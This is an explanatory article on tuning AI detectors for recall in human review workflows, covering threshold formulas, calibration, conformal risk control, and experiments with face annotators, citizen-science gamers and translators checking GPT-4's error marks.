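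Repair time could also change how the two AIs rank. AI B finds 15 more faces than AI A, and these are likely to include small, blurred ones with badly placed boxes. If nine of them took 30 seconds each to repair instead of 1 second to accept, AI B would lose its lead. This is why it was worth removing duplicates and fragments before anyone saw them.

Rare targets could also change which AI takes less time. With ten times as much footage and ten times as many false alarms, the totals would be 500 seconds and 740 seconds. AI B would take 240 seconds longer and find four or five more faces, which is a little under a minute per extra face. That still seems worthwhile for face blurring, but choosing AI B would no longer save time.

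### The price of searching for what the AI missed

Scanning time doesn't affect the comparison because the example makes it equal for both AIs, but it can still be a large part of the total. In the older image-labelling work that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, people took 7.8 seconds per image to check whether any more objects of the same kind remained, which is longer than it takes to draw a box by clicking on four points.

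Xu and colleagues put the minimum time to check every frame of a 900-frame clip at six minutes, or 0.4 seconds per frame, and discarded any shorter completion time. They expected full annotation of a clip to take between 30 minutes and an hour, so checking the frames would account for at least a tenth to a fifth of that time.

Adding six minutes of scanning to the example shows what the search buys.

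| | Time | Team recall |
|---|---|---|
| AI A, annotator searches for misses | 806 s | 95% |
| AI A, annotator only checks boxes | 89 s | 83% |
| AI B, annotator searches for misses | 560 s | 99% |
| AI B, annotator only checks boxes | 158 s | 98% |

An annotator who stops searching for missed faces saves most of her time with either AI. But the team's recall then cannot exceed the AI's, and every real face she deletes by mistake lowers it. Searching takes about a minute per extra face found with AI A and nearly five minutes with AI B, because with AI B she looks through the same footage for only two missing faces.

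Checking AI B's boxes without searching still gives a better result than using AI A with a full search, and takes about a fifth of the time. Whether to go on searching with AI B depends on how much harm one exposed face would do and on having an estimate, from planted faces or a random sample, that only about two faces are left.

Another option is to make the search a separate job. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a system for outlining everything in an image that matches a phrase, such as a type of food. One person accepts or rejects the proposed outlines (masks), another decides only whether any are missing, and a third adds the missing ones. People took an average of 90 seconds per image and phrase when they worked from scratch, 86 when one person started from the proposed masks, and 50 when the work was split into these three jobs. When AI models did both kinds of checking and people only made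 the corrections, the average was 23 seconds of human time.

Nearly all the benefit of splitting the work came from phrases that matched nothing in the image, which made up 88.5% of the mix. The time for these phrases fell from 70 to 30 seconds, while the time for phrases that matched something stayed about the same (205 and 207 seconds). Splitting the work may therefore help most when targets are rare and the main task is to confirm there is nothing to find.

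In video, the same three-job arrangement was slower than working from scratch. People took 3,221 seconds per video and phrase with proposals and 2,307 without, but they outlined 9% more objects with them (an average of 2.76 instead of 2.52). That is about an hour of extra work for each extra object. The proposals drew people's attention to places they might not have looked, but checking and correcting them took more time than they saved. Xu and colleagues' annotators were faster with AI help, so a designer can't assume that either result will carry over to a new task.

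Timing a new task takes some care, because accepting a box may leave no click in the log. The log records when an annotator deletes or draws a box, but not how she divides the rest of her time between checking good boxes and scanning for missed faces. One solution is to have annotators only check the boxes on some clips, and both check and search on other clips of similar difficulty. The difference in time, minus the time spent adding missed faces, is an estimate of the scanning term.

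## Choosing how readily the AI should flag

Once a designer knows what the human and the AI each miss and how long each review action takes, she can set the threshold. With a lower threshold, the AI finds more targets but also raises more false alarms, so she has to decide how many false alarms she will accept for each extra target.

That exchange rate varies widely. In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) ran a lung nodule detector on CT scans, first with a threshold of 0.5 and then with thresholds chosen to find 90% of the nodules. Four radiologists had marked the scans and often disagreed about what was a nodule.

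| What counts as a nodule | Found at 0.5 | False alarms per scan | Found at the 90% setting | False alarms per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 radiologists marked it | 90% | 1.7 | 91% | 2.3 |
| At least 2 marked it | 83% | 2.1 | 91% | 14 |
| At least 1 marked it | 71% | 1.7 | 91% | 118 |

Each extra nodule came with nearly 90 extra false alarms in the second row and about 265 in the third. Hulsman and colleagues concluded that a list that long would have no practical use for a radiologist. The detector had learned only from nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, so it gave the disputed ones low scores.

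### What maximising accuracy or F1 does

If each candidate comes with a trustworthy probability p that it is a real target, the AI maximises accuracy by showing every candidate with p above 50%. This threshold treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

Choosing the cutoff that maximizes F1 doesn't account for the harm of a miss. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that this cutoff is half of the highest F1 the AI can reach, so it can't exceed 50%. If an AI's highest F1 is 0.90, its cutoff is 45%. That AI would hide a candidate with a 40% chance of being an exposed face.

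The cutoff that maximises F1 also depends on the other items in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the AI flags an item with a 10% chance of being a target if it is the most likely one in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cutoff is 1/3, so the AI doesn't flag that item. An AI that can't tell targets from other items maximises its F1 by flagging everything.

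Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calculated the trade-off between false alarms and misses implied by maximising F-scores for a detector of vehicles and pedestrians. Maximising F1 meant accepting about 1.8 false alarms for each miss avoided, and maximising F2, which favours recall, meant accepting about 6.2. Neither number was based on an estimate of how harmful a collision or a needless slowdown would be.

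Both measures also score the AI's output as if nobody would edit it. A reviewer will delete many of the false alarms, so their harm depends on how much of her time they take.

### A rule for a single candidate

OpenAI's code-review team has published an expression that puts these costs in. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI that comments on suspected bugs in proposed code changes. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

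value of showing = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the comment is right, S is the value saved if it is, V is the time and effort of checking it, and F is the further damage if it is a false alarm. The reviewer spends V either way, because she has to check the comment to know whether it is right.

A candidate is worth showing when this value is above zero. Collecting the terms with p gives p × (S + F) > V + F, or

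p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Here are two invented cases, with all the costs expressed as the reviewer's time.

| | Face in a video | Suspected bug |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cost, V | 3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| False-alarm cost, F | 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Value saved, S | 300 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Cutoff | 4/301 = 1.3% | 15/35 = 43% |
| False alarms worth accepting for one more target | 74 | 1.3 |

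The last row, (S − V) / (V + F), expresses the same cutoff as the maximum number of false flags worth accepting for each correct one. The AI should show a box with a 2% chance of being a face, but not a bug report with a 40% chance of being right.

Trębacz and colleagues don't publish values for their costs, and they call their balance an opinionated guess. They accept somewhat lower recall because they think developers will bypass a noisy tool. Developers can give the tool written instructions to report only the most certain and critical bugs, as many bugs as possible, or something in between. The team makes the automatic checks it uses while training code-writing models much more sensitive. This fits the formula, since V is close to zero when no person has to read the flags.

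The cutoff reduces to a simpler rule in two special cases. If there is no reviewer and V is zero, it becomes 1 / (1 + S/F), the rule Taylor and colleagues use for their driving detector. If F is zero and S is the time it takes to draw a box, it becomes check time divided by draw time, as in the box-drawing experiments described earlier.

The cutoff applies to each candidate separately, so the AI's threshold can be bad even when its average precision is above the cutoff. Suppose a bug finder reports 100 suspected bugs that are each 80% likely to be real and another 100 that are each 10% likely. Its average precision is 45%, just above the 43% cutoff. Each likely report saves 13 minutes and each unlikely one wastes 11.5, so showing all 200 saves 150 minutes, while showing only the likely ones would save 1,300.

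S is the hardest number to supply because it requires judging how bad a miss is. Doubling it in the face example halves the cutoff to 0.7%. Trying several values is a useful way to check whether the choice of threshold changes. The rule also assumes that the fiftieth false alarm does no more harm than the first, which is doubtful if false alarms make reviewers careless.

### Counting only what the flag adds

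A flag on a face the annotator was about to box anyway doesn't prevent a miss. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, make the comparison with unaided work explicit for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They define a suggestion's value as the time she would have needed without it, minus the time she needs with it. It should appear only if

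chance of acceptance > (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

where writing time is what she needs to write the code herself, and editing time is what she spends fixing a suggestion she has accepted.

The same comparison works for searches. Let h be the chance that the reviewer would find the target without the flag, M the harm of a miss, and T the time the flag saves if she would have found the target anyway. Then

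S = (1 − h) × M + h × T

In the face example, we assume M is 300 seconds and T, the time it takes to add a missed face, is 30 seconds. If she would never have found the face, S is 300 and the cutoff is 1.3%, as before. If she would have found it nine times in ten, S falls to 57 and the cutoff rises to 6.9%. If she would always have found it, the cutoff is 13%.

Designers can count human misses separately for each kind of target and use those counts to set the AI's threshold for each. People often overlook small faces at the edge of a crowd, for example, so these should have a lower threshold than large faces in the middle of the frame.

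### A score is not a probability

The rule uses the probability p, but a detector produces a score, which may not equal p. A box that just passes Xu and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 doesn't necessarily have a 1% chance of containing a face. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that, for example, about 30% of the boxes scored 0.3 contain a face.

The simplest way to calibrate an AI is to sort labelled candidates into bins by score and count the real targets in each bin. If 12 of 1,000 boxes scored between 0.01 and 0.05 are faces, a box in that range has about a 1.2% chance of being a face, just under the 1.3% cutoff. But the 95% interval is about 0.6% to 2.1%, so even 1,000 boxes are too few to tell which side of the cutoff the bin is on.

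*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reviews smoother methods. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and temperature scaling divides the detector's internal scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. None of these methods makes the AI better at finding targets. An AI that gave every candidate the same average probability would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell targets from other candidates.

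A correction may also fail outside the conditions it was fitted under. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested how well two object detectors could indicate that a region of an image was empty. For regions of one size, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002. For regions of other sizes, the same correction left the error about as high as it was without it.

Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate p from each box's score, size, position and overlap with other boxes. On ordinary road footage, its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. But in fog, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9.1% contained real objects. A cutoff at 9.1% would therefore hide some boxes in fog that were worth showing.

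Language models can state their confidence in words, but those statements need the same check. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random but stated suitably low confidence.

### How rare targets multiply false alarms

The drop in precision when targets are rare is easier to compare with the cutoff when it is written as false alarms per target found:

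false alarms per target found = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × false-alarm rate / recall

Suppose an AI finds 90% of targets and flags 1% of empty items. In 100,000 items, it produces the following.

| Prevalence | Targets found | False alarms | False alarms per target found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |

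At a prevalence of 0.1%, an AI that reports bugs already produces more than the 1.3 false alarms per target that the example allowed. The face detector stays within its limit of 74 until prevalence drops to between 0.1% and 0.01%. Once an AI exceeds its limit, the drawbacks of showing the whole list outweigh the benefits, although the highest-scoring part may still be worth showing.

Calibration has to follow prevalence too. If the targets and the empty items look the same as before and only the mix has changed, the odds on each candidate change in proportion to the odds of meeting a target:

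new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A candidate may have a 30% chance of being real when prevalence is 10%. With the same score, its chance is just under 4% when prevalence is 1%, and about 0.4% when it is 0.1%. A team that wants to save the reviewer's time will therefore set the threshold too low if it calibrates its AI on a test set where targets are much more common than in ordinary work.

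### Setting the threshold to meet a recall target

Sometimes nobody can agree on a price for a miss, but a client or regulator will name a recall, such as 90%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for choosing a threshold that meets such a target on average. For face detection it goes like this:

1. Collect n clips that contain faces and resemble the clips the AI will process later. Have people mark every face.
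2. Run the AI once and keep all its candidates with their scores.
3. For each possible threshold, work out the share of faces the AI would miss in each clip, and add up the n shares.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (sum of miss shares + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α, the miss rate you are willing to accept.

Suppose there are 49 clips and α is 10%.

| Threshold | Sum of miss shares | Average miss share | (Sum + 1) / 50 |
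|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.8 | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| 0.30 | 6.4 | 13.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.10 | 4.4 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.05 | 3.4 | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 3.1% | 5.0% |

The threshold to use is 0.05. A threshold of 0.10 fails once we add 1 to the sum, even though it missed only 9% in these clips. We add the 1 to account for the next, unseen clip, assuming the worst case, in which the AI misses every face in it. This correction hardly matters with thousands of clips, but with fewer than nine, no threshold can meet a 10% target because 1 / (n + 1) is already above 10%.

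The formula is easy to get backwards. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a parameter that grows as the AI flags more, and they take its smallest acceptable value. Raising an ordinary threshold makes the AI flag less, so there one needs the largest acceptable value. Hulsman and colleagues and *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) both print the formula with an ordinary threshold and the smallest value, which, taken literally, would make the AI flag everything.

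The method can be used with any detector, however its scores are distributed and whether or not they are calibrated. But it assumes that the new clip is exchangeable with the old ones, which in practice means that they could all have been drawn from the same pool in any order. The loss must never rise as the threshold falls, and it must have a known maximum, which is 1 when the loss is the share missed. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set α at 10% and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of polyp pixels missed was 9.87%.

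That is an average over many calibration sets and many new images, so the miss rate on a particular clip can be much higher. Related methods keep the average miss rate below the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%, but they need more labelled examples to avoid flagging far more.

The method also controls the share of faces missed in each clip, averaged across clips, which can differ from the share of all faces missed. Hulsman and colleagues give the example of a detector that finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another. It finds 83% of all the nodules, but its average recall per scan is 70%. They chose the average per scan because it protects patients whose few nodules are hard to see. For face blurring, a better loss would be the share of people whose face is left visible in at least one frame. The method also works with that loss, as long as lowering the threshold never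 exposes anyone new.

A guarantee of this kind covers only the AI's list of candidates, and only the targets in the answer key. If the people who marked the clips overlooked the faintest faces, the AI can miss those too and still meet the guarantee. The team's final recall may be higher than the AI's if the reviewer adds missed faces, or lower if she deletes real ones.

### What breaks the guarantee

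The assumption most likely to fail is that new material will resemble the material used to calibrate the threshold. Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 20% on missed objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the AI missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for night-time images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

Calibrating separately for each condition requires enough labelled examples of each. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser-based detectors for vehicles, notes that the guarantee for a subset becomes uninformative when the subset has few data points. A designer who knows how the mix of conditions will change can instead give more weight to calibration clips from the conditions that will become more common.

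Some targets also go undetected at every threshold. Taylor and colleagues' detector produced no box for 11% to 18% of the objects even at its lowest setting, so no threshold could have brought its misses down to 10%. Only a different detector or a person searching independently can find those objects.

A guarantee can also be about the wrong quantity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied a model that predicts which lung-cancer patients will die within two years. Patients it rates as low-risk are released without human review. The usual guarantee is that the model's answer is compatible with the truth for 90% of all patients. But only 22.8% of patients died within two years, so if every error were among those who died, the model could be wrong about 44% of them (0.1 / 0.228) and still meet the guarantee.

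Something close to this happened when Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for the lower prevalence. The share of patients needing review fell from 100% to 42.5%, and the overall guarantee still held, but the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die. A separate threshold for those patients cut this to 1.7% but sent 95.6% of all patients back to review. The calibration data contained only about seven deaths on average, and a 10% limit requires at least nine. A designer should therefore state the guarantee as a share of targets and count the labelled targets, because empty clips contribute nothing to it.

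Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extend these methods in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. They first calibrate the threshold, then how far to enlarge each box so that it covers the whole object. This is useful for blurring, where a box that cuts off half a face is not much better than a miss.

Precision is harder to guarantee than recall because it can rise or fall as the threshold moves, and the original method can then fail badly. Angelopoulos (2026) proves guarantees for such cases in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* and applies them to the share of false alarms in tumour outlines. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the original method exceeds its limit by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), where m is the number of thresholds tried and n is the number of examples. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 examples,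 that is about 0.07, ignoring constant factors, which is large compared with a limit of 0.10.

Training the detector to account for the guaranteed limit on misses can also reduce the false positives that come with high recall. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) did this for tumour outlining and cut the false-positive rate by an average of 23% to 42% under the same limit on misses.

Taylor and colleagues plan to combine a recall target with a penalty for each miss by calculating a setting from each and using whichever flags more. The recall target then acts as a minimum, and the AI flags more when the extra candidates are worth the reviewer's time.

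### Removing false alarms cheaply

Before raising the threshold, it helps to remove candidates that are easy to recognise as useless. Xu and colleagues' high-recall AI used two filters for this, one that merged duplicate boxes and one that dropped very short tracks. Dropping short tracks is safe when most of them are false alarms, as they were there. Merging duplicates, or non-maximum suppression, is a standard step in object detection, but too much of it can delete real targets that are close together, such as two faces side by side. In one comparison by Taylor and colleagues, a stricter setting that also merged boxes of different object types lowered a standard accuracy score from 53.2 to 51.6 out of 100.

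A candidate's location can also show that it is a false positive. Hulsman and colleagues used a second model to outline the lungs and discarded every candidate outside them. They kept the outline generous because no threshold could recover a nodule discarded at this stage.

A team can also train a filter on reviewers' past decisions. Mozannar and colleagues used records of 168,000 Copilot suggestions to 535 programmers to predict which ones people would reject. They calculated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of its suggestions, 95% of which programmers would have rejected anyway. This is riskier in a search for targets, because reviewers sometimes delete real faces and a filter trained on their deletions would learn to hide similar ones.

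The cutoff for single candidates also applies to filters. A filter is worth using if the share of real targets among the candidates it removes is below the cutoff. In the face example, a filter that drops 500 short tracks is worthwhile if 5 of them are faces (1%) but not if 10 are (2%). A designer can check this with an elusion test on the dropped tracks. If a random sample of 300 contains no faces, the true share is probably below 1%. Filters should be in place before anyone calibrates the threshold, so that any targets they remove count as misses.

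## Three experiments with AI tuned for recall

If people can reject a false alarm much faster than they can find and mark a missed target, a high-recall AI should help them work faster and miss fewer targets. Three experiments published between 2022 and 2024 tested versions of this idea with face annotators, players of a citizen-science game and professional translators. The AI they used is now old: a face detector from 2019, a simulated model that was right 75% of the time, and GPT-4.

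### Faces in video

For their main study, Xu and colleagues divided 78 professional annotators into three groups of 26. Everyone annotated the same 24 clips of indoor social activities, taken from a public collection of first-person videos. One group drew all its boxes by hand, another started from the high-precision AI's boxes, and the third started from the high-recall AI's boxes. The last two groups knew they were working with an AI but not that it had two versions. All the annotators earned their usual hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to hurry.

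| | Hours per clip | AI's F1 before review | Final F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators alone | 1.05 | | 94.5% |
| With the high-precision AI | 0.91 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| With the high-recall AI | 0.73 | 90.9% | 96.8% |

Compared with working by hand, the high-precision AI saved about 8 minutes per clip. The high-recall AI saved about 19 minutes, or 30%. Both teams also had a higher F1 than either the human or the AI alone. The high-recall team started from a worse set of boxes but reached the same F1 as the high-precision team in 20% less time.

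The high-recall team also had higher recall than the high-precision team. Since the two had almost the same F1, the high-recall team's precision was presumably a little lower. Xu and colleagues report that the difference in recall is statistically significant (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time), though with about 600 clips per group, even a small difference can be significant. Their plots of the recall scores suggest that much of the benefit came from avoiding very poor results in clips with three or more faces, where annotators had the most to keep track of.

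In clips with about one face at a time, neither AI saved a significant amount of time. The annotation tool already works well at automatically filling in boxes for a single face. With two or more faces, the high-recall team was faster than both other groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that a company could skip the AI for footage with only one person.

The high-recall AI helped a wider range of annotators than the high-precision AI did. Annotators with less than 17 months' experience and those with more both worked faster with the high-recall AI than by hand, but only the more experienced group was faster with the high-precision AI. Both AIs improved the more experienced group's recall, while only the high-recall AI improved the less experienced group's, and that result was barely significant (p just under 0.05).

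### Was recall the cause?

The two AIs differed in their trackers (the software that links boxes across frames) as well as their thresholds. The high-precision AI used ByteTrack, a tracker built for fully automatic use. Xu and colleagues wrote the other tracker and gave it the filters for duplicates and short tracks. Some of the time saved could therefore have come from tidier tracks.

Separating the two causes would take four versions of the AI, one for each combination of tracker and threshold, but the experiment had only two. A threshold of 0.01 might have been unusable with ByteTrack, because the annotators would have faced many overlapping boxes. So the results support lowering the threshold and cleaning up the candidates together, but they don't show the effect of lowering the threshold alone.

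The answer key is another weakness. Nobody had marked the clips beforehand, so Xu and colleagues combined the participants' own submissions into a consensus, which an expert then reviewed and refined. They used equal numbers of manual and AI-assisted submissions for each clip to keep the key neutral. But everyone who accepts an AI's box submits exactly the same box, while people who draw by hand each place theirs slightly differently. The consensus may therefore have been closer to the AI's boxes, which would inflate both assisted teams' scores. It would also omit any face that the participants and the expert all missed.

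None of this affects the measured hours, but the timing had other problems. The tool's timer kept running when an annotator left a task open, and it restarted from zero when she returned to saved work. Xu and colleagues discarded 420 of the 2,780 times (15%) as implausibly short or far above the group's median. The group working by hand also had slightly more of the experienced annotators, who were slower than the newer ones. These problems could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to explain a 30% saving.

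The statistical tests have a more serious problem, because they seem to count every clip as an independent observation, even though each annotator contributed up to 24. A slow person is slow on all of them. The usual correction is

effective number of clips = clips / (1 + (clips per person − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If ρ is 0.2, the 624 clips assigned to a group carry about as much information as 111 independent ones. The difference in hours would survive this. The test statistic was 48.6, and dividing it by the same factor of 5.6 leaves 8.7, which is still clearly significant. The recall advantage might not survive, so the evidence that a high-recall AI saves time is stronger than the evidence that it helps people find more faces.

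### After the AI was gone

All three groups then annotated 12 more clips by hand. The high-precision group was slower than both other groups, especially in clips with many faces, even though its annotators had spent two or three weeks adding the faces their AI missed. Most of the slowdown came from the less experienced annotators. The group also had lower recall than the former high-recall group, and this difference came mainly from experienced annotators.

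Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Working with a tracker that wasn't designed for people to use may have interfered with how newer annotators learned the job. Annotators may also have come to regard the high-precision AI's incomplete set of boxes as good enough, while those using the high-recall AI saw nearly every face boxed and so adopted a higher standard.

Both explanations are conjecture. The study didn't measure what standard the annotators were aiming for, or how fast each one worked before it began. The high-precision group had only 14 less experienced annotators, so a few who had always been slow could have produced much of the effect. If the tracker was the cause, a high-precision AI with a better tracker might do no harm.

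The recall result compares two groups that had both lost their AI, so it doesn't show that the high-precision group fell below people who had always worked by hand. Some members of the high-recall group also had very low recall in the hardest clips once the AI was gone, and most of the poor results came from newer annotators.

Annotators' opinions were also inconclusive. Right after working with an AI, both groups said it had made the task easier. After annotating clips without it, they preferred working by hand in several respects. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI had led some annotators to work to a higher standard than they would have chosen.

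### Changing only the tuning

An earlier experiment avoided the problem of the two trackers by simulating the AI. For *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that produces data for Alzheimer's research. Players watch short clips of blood vessels in the brains of mice and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Each player judged 40 clips alone, practised on another 40 with the AI's advice and the right answers, and then judged a final 40 with only the advice. Half the clips in each round showed a stall.

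Every version of the AI was right on 75% of the clips, but the versions made different kinds of errors.

| AI | Stalls it caught | Flowing vessels it got right | Players' accuracy alone | Players' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 66% | 72% |
| High-precision | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 66% | 72% |
| High-recall | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 68% | 77% |

The advice improved accuracy overall, but the three versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.55). This result is only weak evidence that tuning makes no difference, because the test had about a 15% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the table.

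Inkpen and colleagues then split the players by how well they had done alone. The 16 weakest rose from 51% to 67%, still well below the AI's 75%. The nine strongest stayed at 88%. The 33 in the middle rose from 68% to 74% on average, though 11 of them got worse. Eight players in this middle group had the high-recall AI. They improved from 70% to 80%, and six of them beat the AI. Players in the middle group who had the other two versions gained about 4 points.

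The results from those eight people are weak evidence. Their improvement was significant and the improvements in the other two groups were not, but this doesn't show that the gains differed. Inkpen and colleagues report a significant effect of tuning among the middling players (p = 0.043), but their test averages each player's accuracy over the rounds with and without the AI, so it includes the slight lead the eight had before they saw any advice. The relevant figure is the extra gain of about 6 points. Each round had only 40 clips, so chance in the players' answers gives that gain a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% interval of about −2 to 14.

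Players working alone caught 57% of the stalls but got 75% of the flowing vessels right, so they had more to gain from help with misses. With the high-recall AI, the share of stalls they caught rose from 59% to 72%. With the high-precision AI, it rose only from 56% to 60%, but their accuracy on flowing vessels clearly improved, from 75% to 84%. People improved significantly only on the measure where the AI was better than they were, which is a good reason to find out what reviewers miss before choosing a threshold.

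Players were also better at rejecting a false alarm than at correcting a missed stall. They accepted about a third of the high-recall AI's wrong answers, nine in ten of which were false alarms, and about half of the high-precision AI's wrong answers, nine in ten of which were missed stalls. They seem to have done this without knowing which kind of error their AI tended to make. With either version, most of those who answered a question about this thought the AI made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled clips.

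But the players also rejected many of the stalls that the high-recall AI found. The AI caught 95% of the stalls and the players using it caught 72%, so about five stalls in every 20 were lost in review. The players were slightly more accurate than the AI because they removed many false alarms. In a task where a miss is as serious as leaving a face exposed, they would have made the result worse.

The experiment also left out the hardest part of a search, which is looking for targets in places the AI didn't flag. Players only had to answer yes or no about one outlined vessel. The three versions of the AI have equal accuracy only because half the clips showed a stall. In the ordinary game, flowing vessels are four times as common as stalled ones. At that ratio, the high-precision AI would be right on 87% of clips and the high-recall AI on 63%, and players would have far more false alarms to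 reject for each additional stall they found.

### Errors in translations

Checking a translation is a search task because an error can be anywhere in the text. Researchers who compare translation systems pay people to highlight each error, label it minor or major, and score the passage from 0 to 100. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 highlight likely errors first, erring on the side of marking too much. Twenty-one professional translators then corrected its marks and scored the passages. The study used 207 English passages, averaging 18 words, each with 13 German translations.

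This study compared its results with those of people who had marked the same material unaided in an earlier experiment, *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). It did not include a high-precision AI.

| | Unaided | After GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 58 s | 52 s |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per error, as reported | 71 s | 31 s |
| Time per error, from the first two rows | 129 s | 32 s |

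Zouhar and colleagues emphasise that the time per error fell by more than half, from 71 seconds to 31. The second figure fits their other numbers, but the first doesn't, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 errors is 129 seconds per error. They don't explain how they calculated the 71 seconds. They may have left out passages in which the annotator marked nothing.

Time per error is a misleading measure here because GPT-4 had marked most of the errors, 1.51 per passage, before anyone looked. If people had still spent 58 seconds on each passage and left GPT-4's marks unchanged, the time per error would have dropped to 38 seconds. Time per passage, which fell by only 10%, is a better measure for planning a budget.

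Even that six-second saving is uncertain, because it is about as large as the difference between two ways of calculating the time for unaided work. Annotators took breaks lasting from minutes to hours, and Kocmi and colleagues found that the result depended on how they accounted for those breaks. It was 29 seconds per passage when they took the median of everyone's pooled times and 34 seconds when they averaged each person's median.

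### Are the extra marks real errors?

The assisted translators marked more than three times as many errors, but that is an improvement only if the extra marks are right. Part of the increase may come from who did the marking. The unaided figure of 0.45 errors per passage matches a run by eight bilingual annotators. Kocmi and colleagues repeated the task with ten translators, a closer match for the assisted group, and those translators marked 1.00 error per passage.

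There were certainly more errors to find. Experts who had marked the same translations for WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, found 3.37 errors per passage. Their marks covered 93% of the eight annotators' marks, but the annotators' marks covered only 29% of theirs. Both percentages are generous because a single shared character counted as a match. Many of GPT-4's extra marks could therefore be real errors that the unaided annotators missed.

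The translators' corrections offer some further evidence. When GPT-4 marked one error in a passage, they deleted the mark 28% of the time. When it marked none, which happened in about a quarter of passages, they added none 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues take the 88% figure as confirmation that GPT-4 has high recall. But translators may check an unmarked passage less carefully, and if so, their agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4 missed nothing.

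A later study by a Google team, *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), suggests that GPT-4 missed many errors. Professional translators reviewed error marks made by GPT-4 and by a version of Google's Gemini. For every 100 AI marks, they deleted 25 to 29 and added 174 to 202. When they worked from scratch, they found 2.7 times as many errors as the AIs did. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that two automatic systems, one based on GPT-4o, covered only 33% to 44% of the errors that highly skilled translators identified.

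So whether GPT-4 counts as a high-recall AI depends on the people it works with. It flags errors readily compared with annotators who mark one error in every two passages, but it leaves experts to do most of the searching, so it saves them little time. The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues worked 12% faster with the AI's marks on Chinese-English translations but only 2% faster on English-German ones.

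Some false marks also get through. Riley and colleagues planted major errors where there were none, and translators left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. A few people did most of the damage, including one who kept 79%. We can use these results for a rough estimate of how many of the AI's own false marks survive:

share of marks that are false = share deleted / chance of deleting a false mark

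For English-German, this is 24.9% / 70.8%, so about 35 of every 100 AI marks would be false. Translators deleted 25 of every 100, which would leave about 10 false marks. For Chinese-English, the same calculation leaves about 6. The calculation assumes that translators never delete a correct mark and that the AI's own mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones. The AI's mistakes are probably harder to spot, because the planted marks were on randomly chosen words.

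On balance, the assisted work was still better. Riley and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted work with annotations that people had made and rechecked without AI. In nearly every comparison, translators who started from the AI's marks agreed with those annotations more closely than translators who started from nothing. The AI mainly improved the marking for about the same effort, and the experts did much of that marking themselves.

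### Errors the AI didn't mark

A high-recall AI might make people stop looking for what it missed. To test this, Zouhar and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words and left those words unmarked. Translators who worked with GPT-4's marks highlighted 71% of these planted errors, compared with 56% for unaided annotators.

This is only partly reassuring. A sudden mention of squirrels is easier to notice than a subtly wrong verb, and the two groups were different people. Kocmi and colleagues also gave the same planted errors to unaided annotators who had experience with a more detailed marking scheme, and those annotators caught 76%. Unaided annotators also did better at scoring. They gave the damaged translation a lower score than the intact one in 86% of cases, compared with 76% for assisted translators.

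The translators did react to the AI's failures. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the one just after. They made about as many corrections at the end of the job as at the beginning, so there was no sign that they became more careless.

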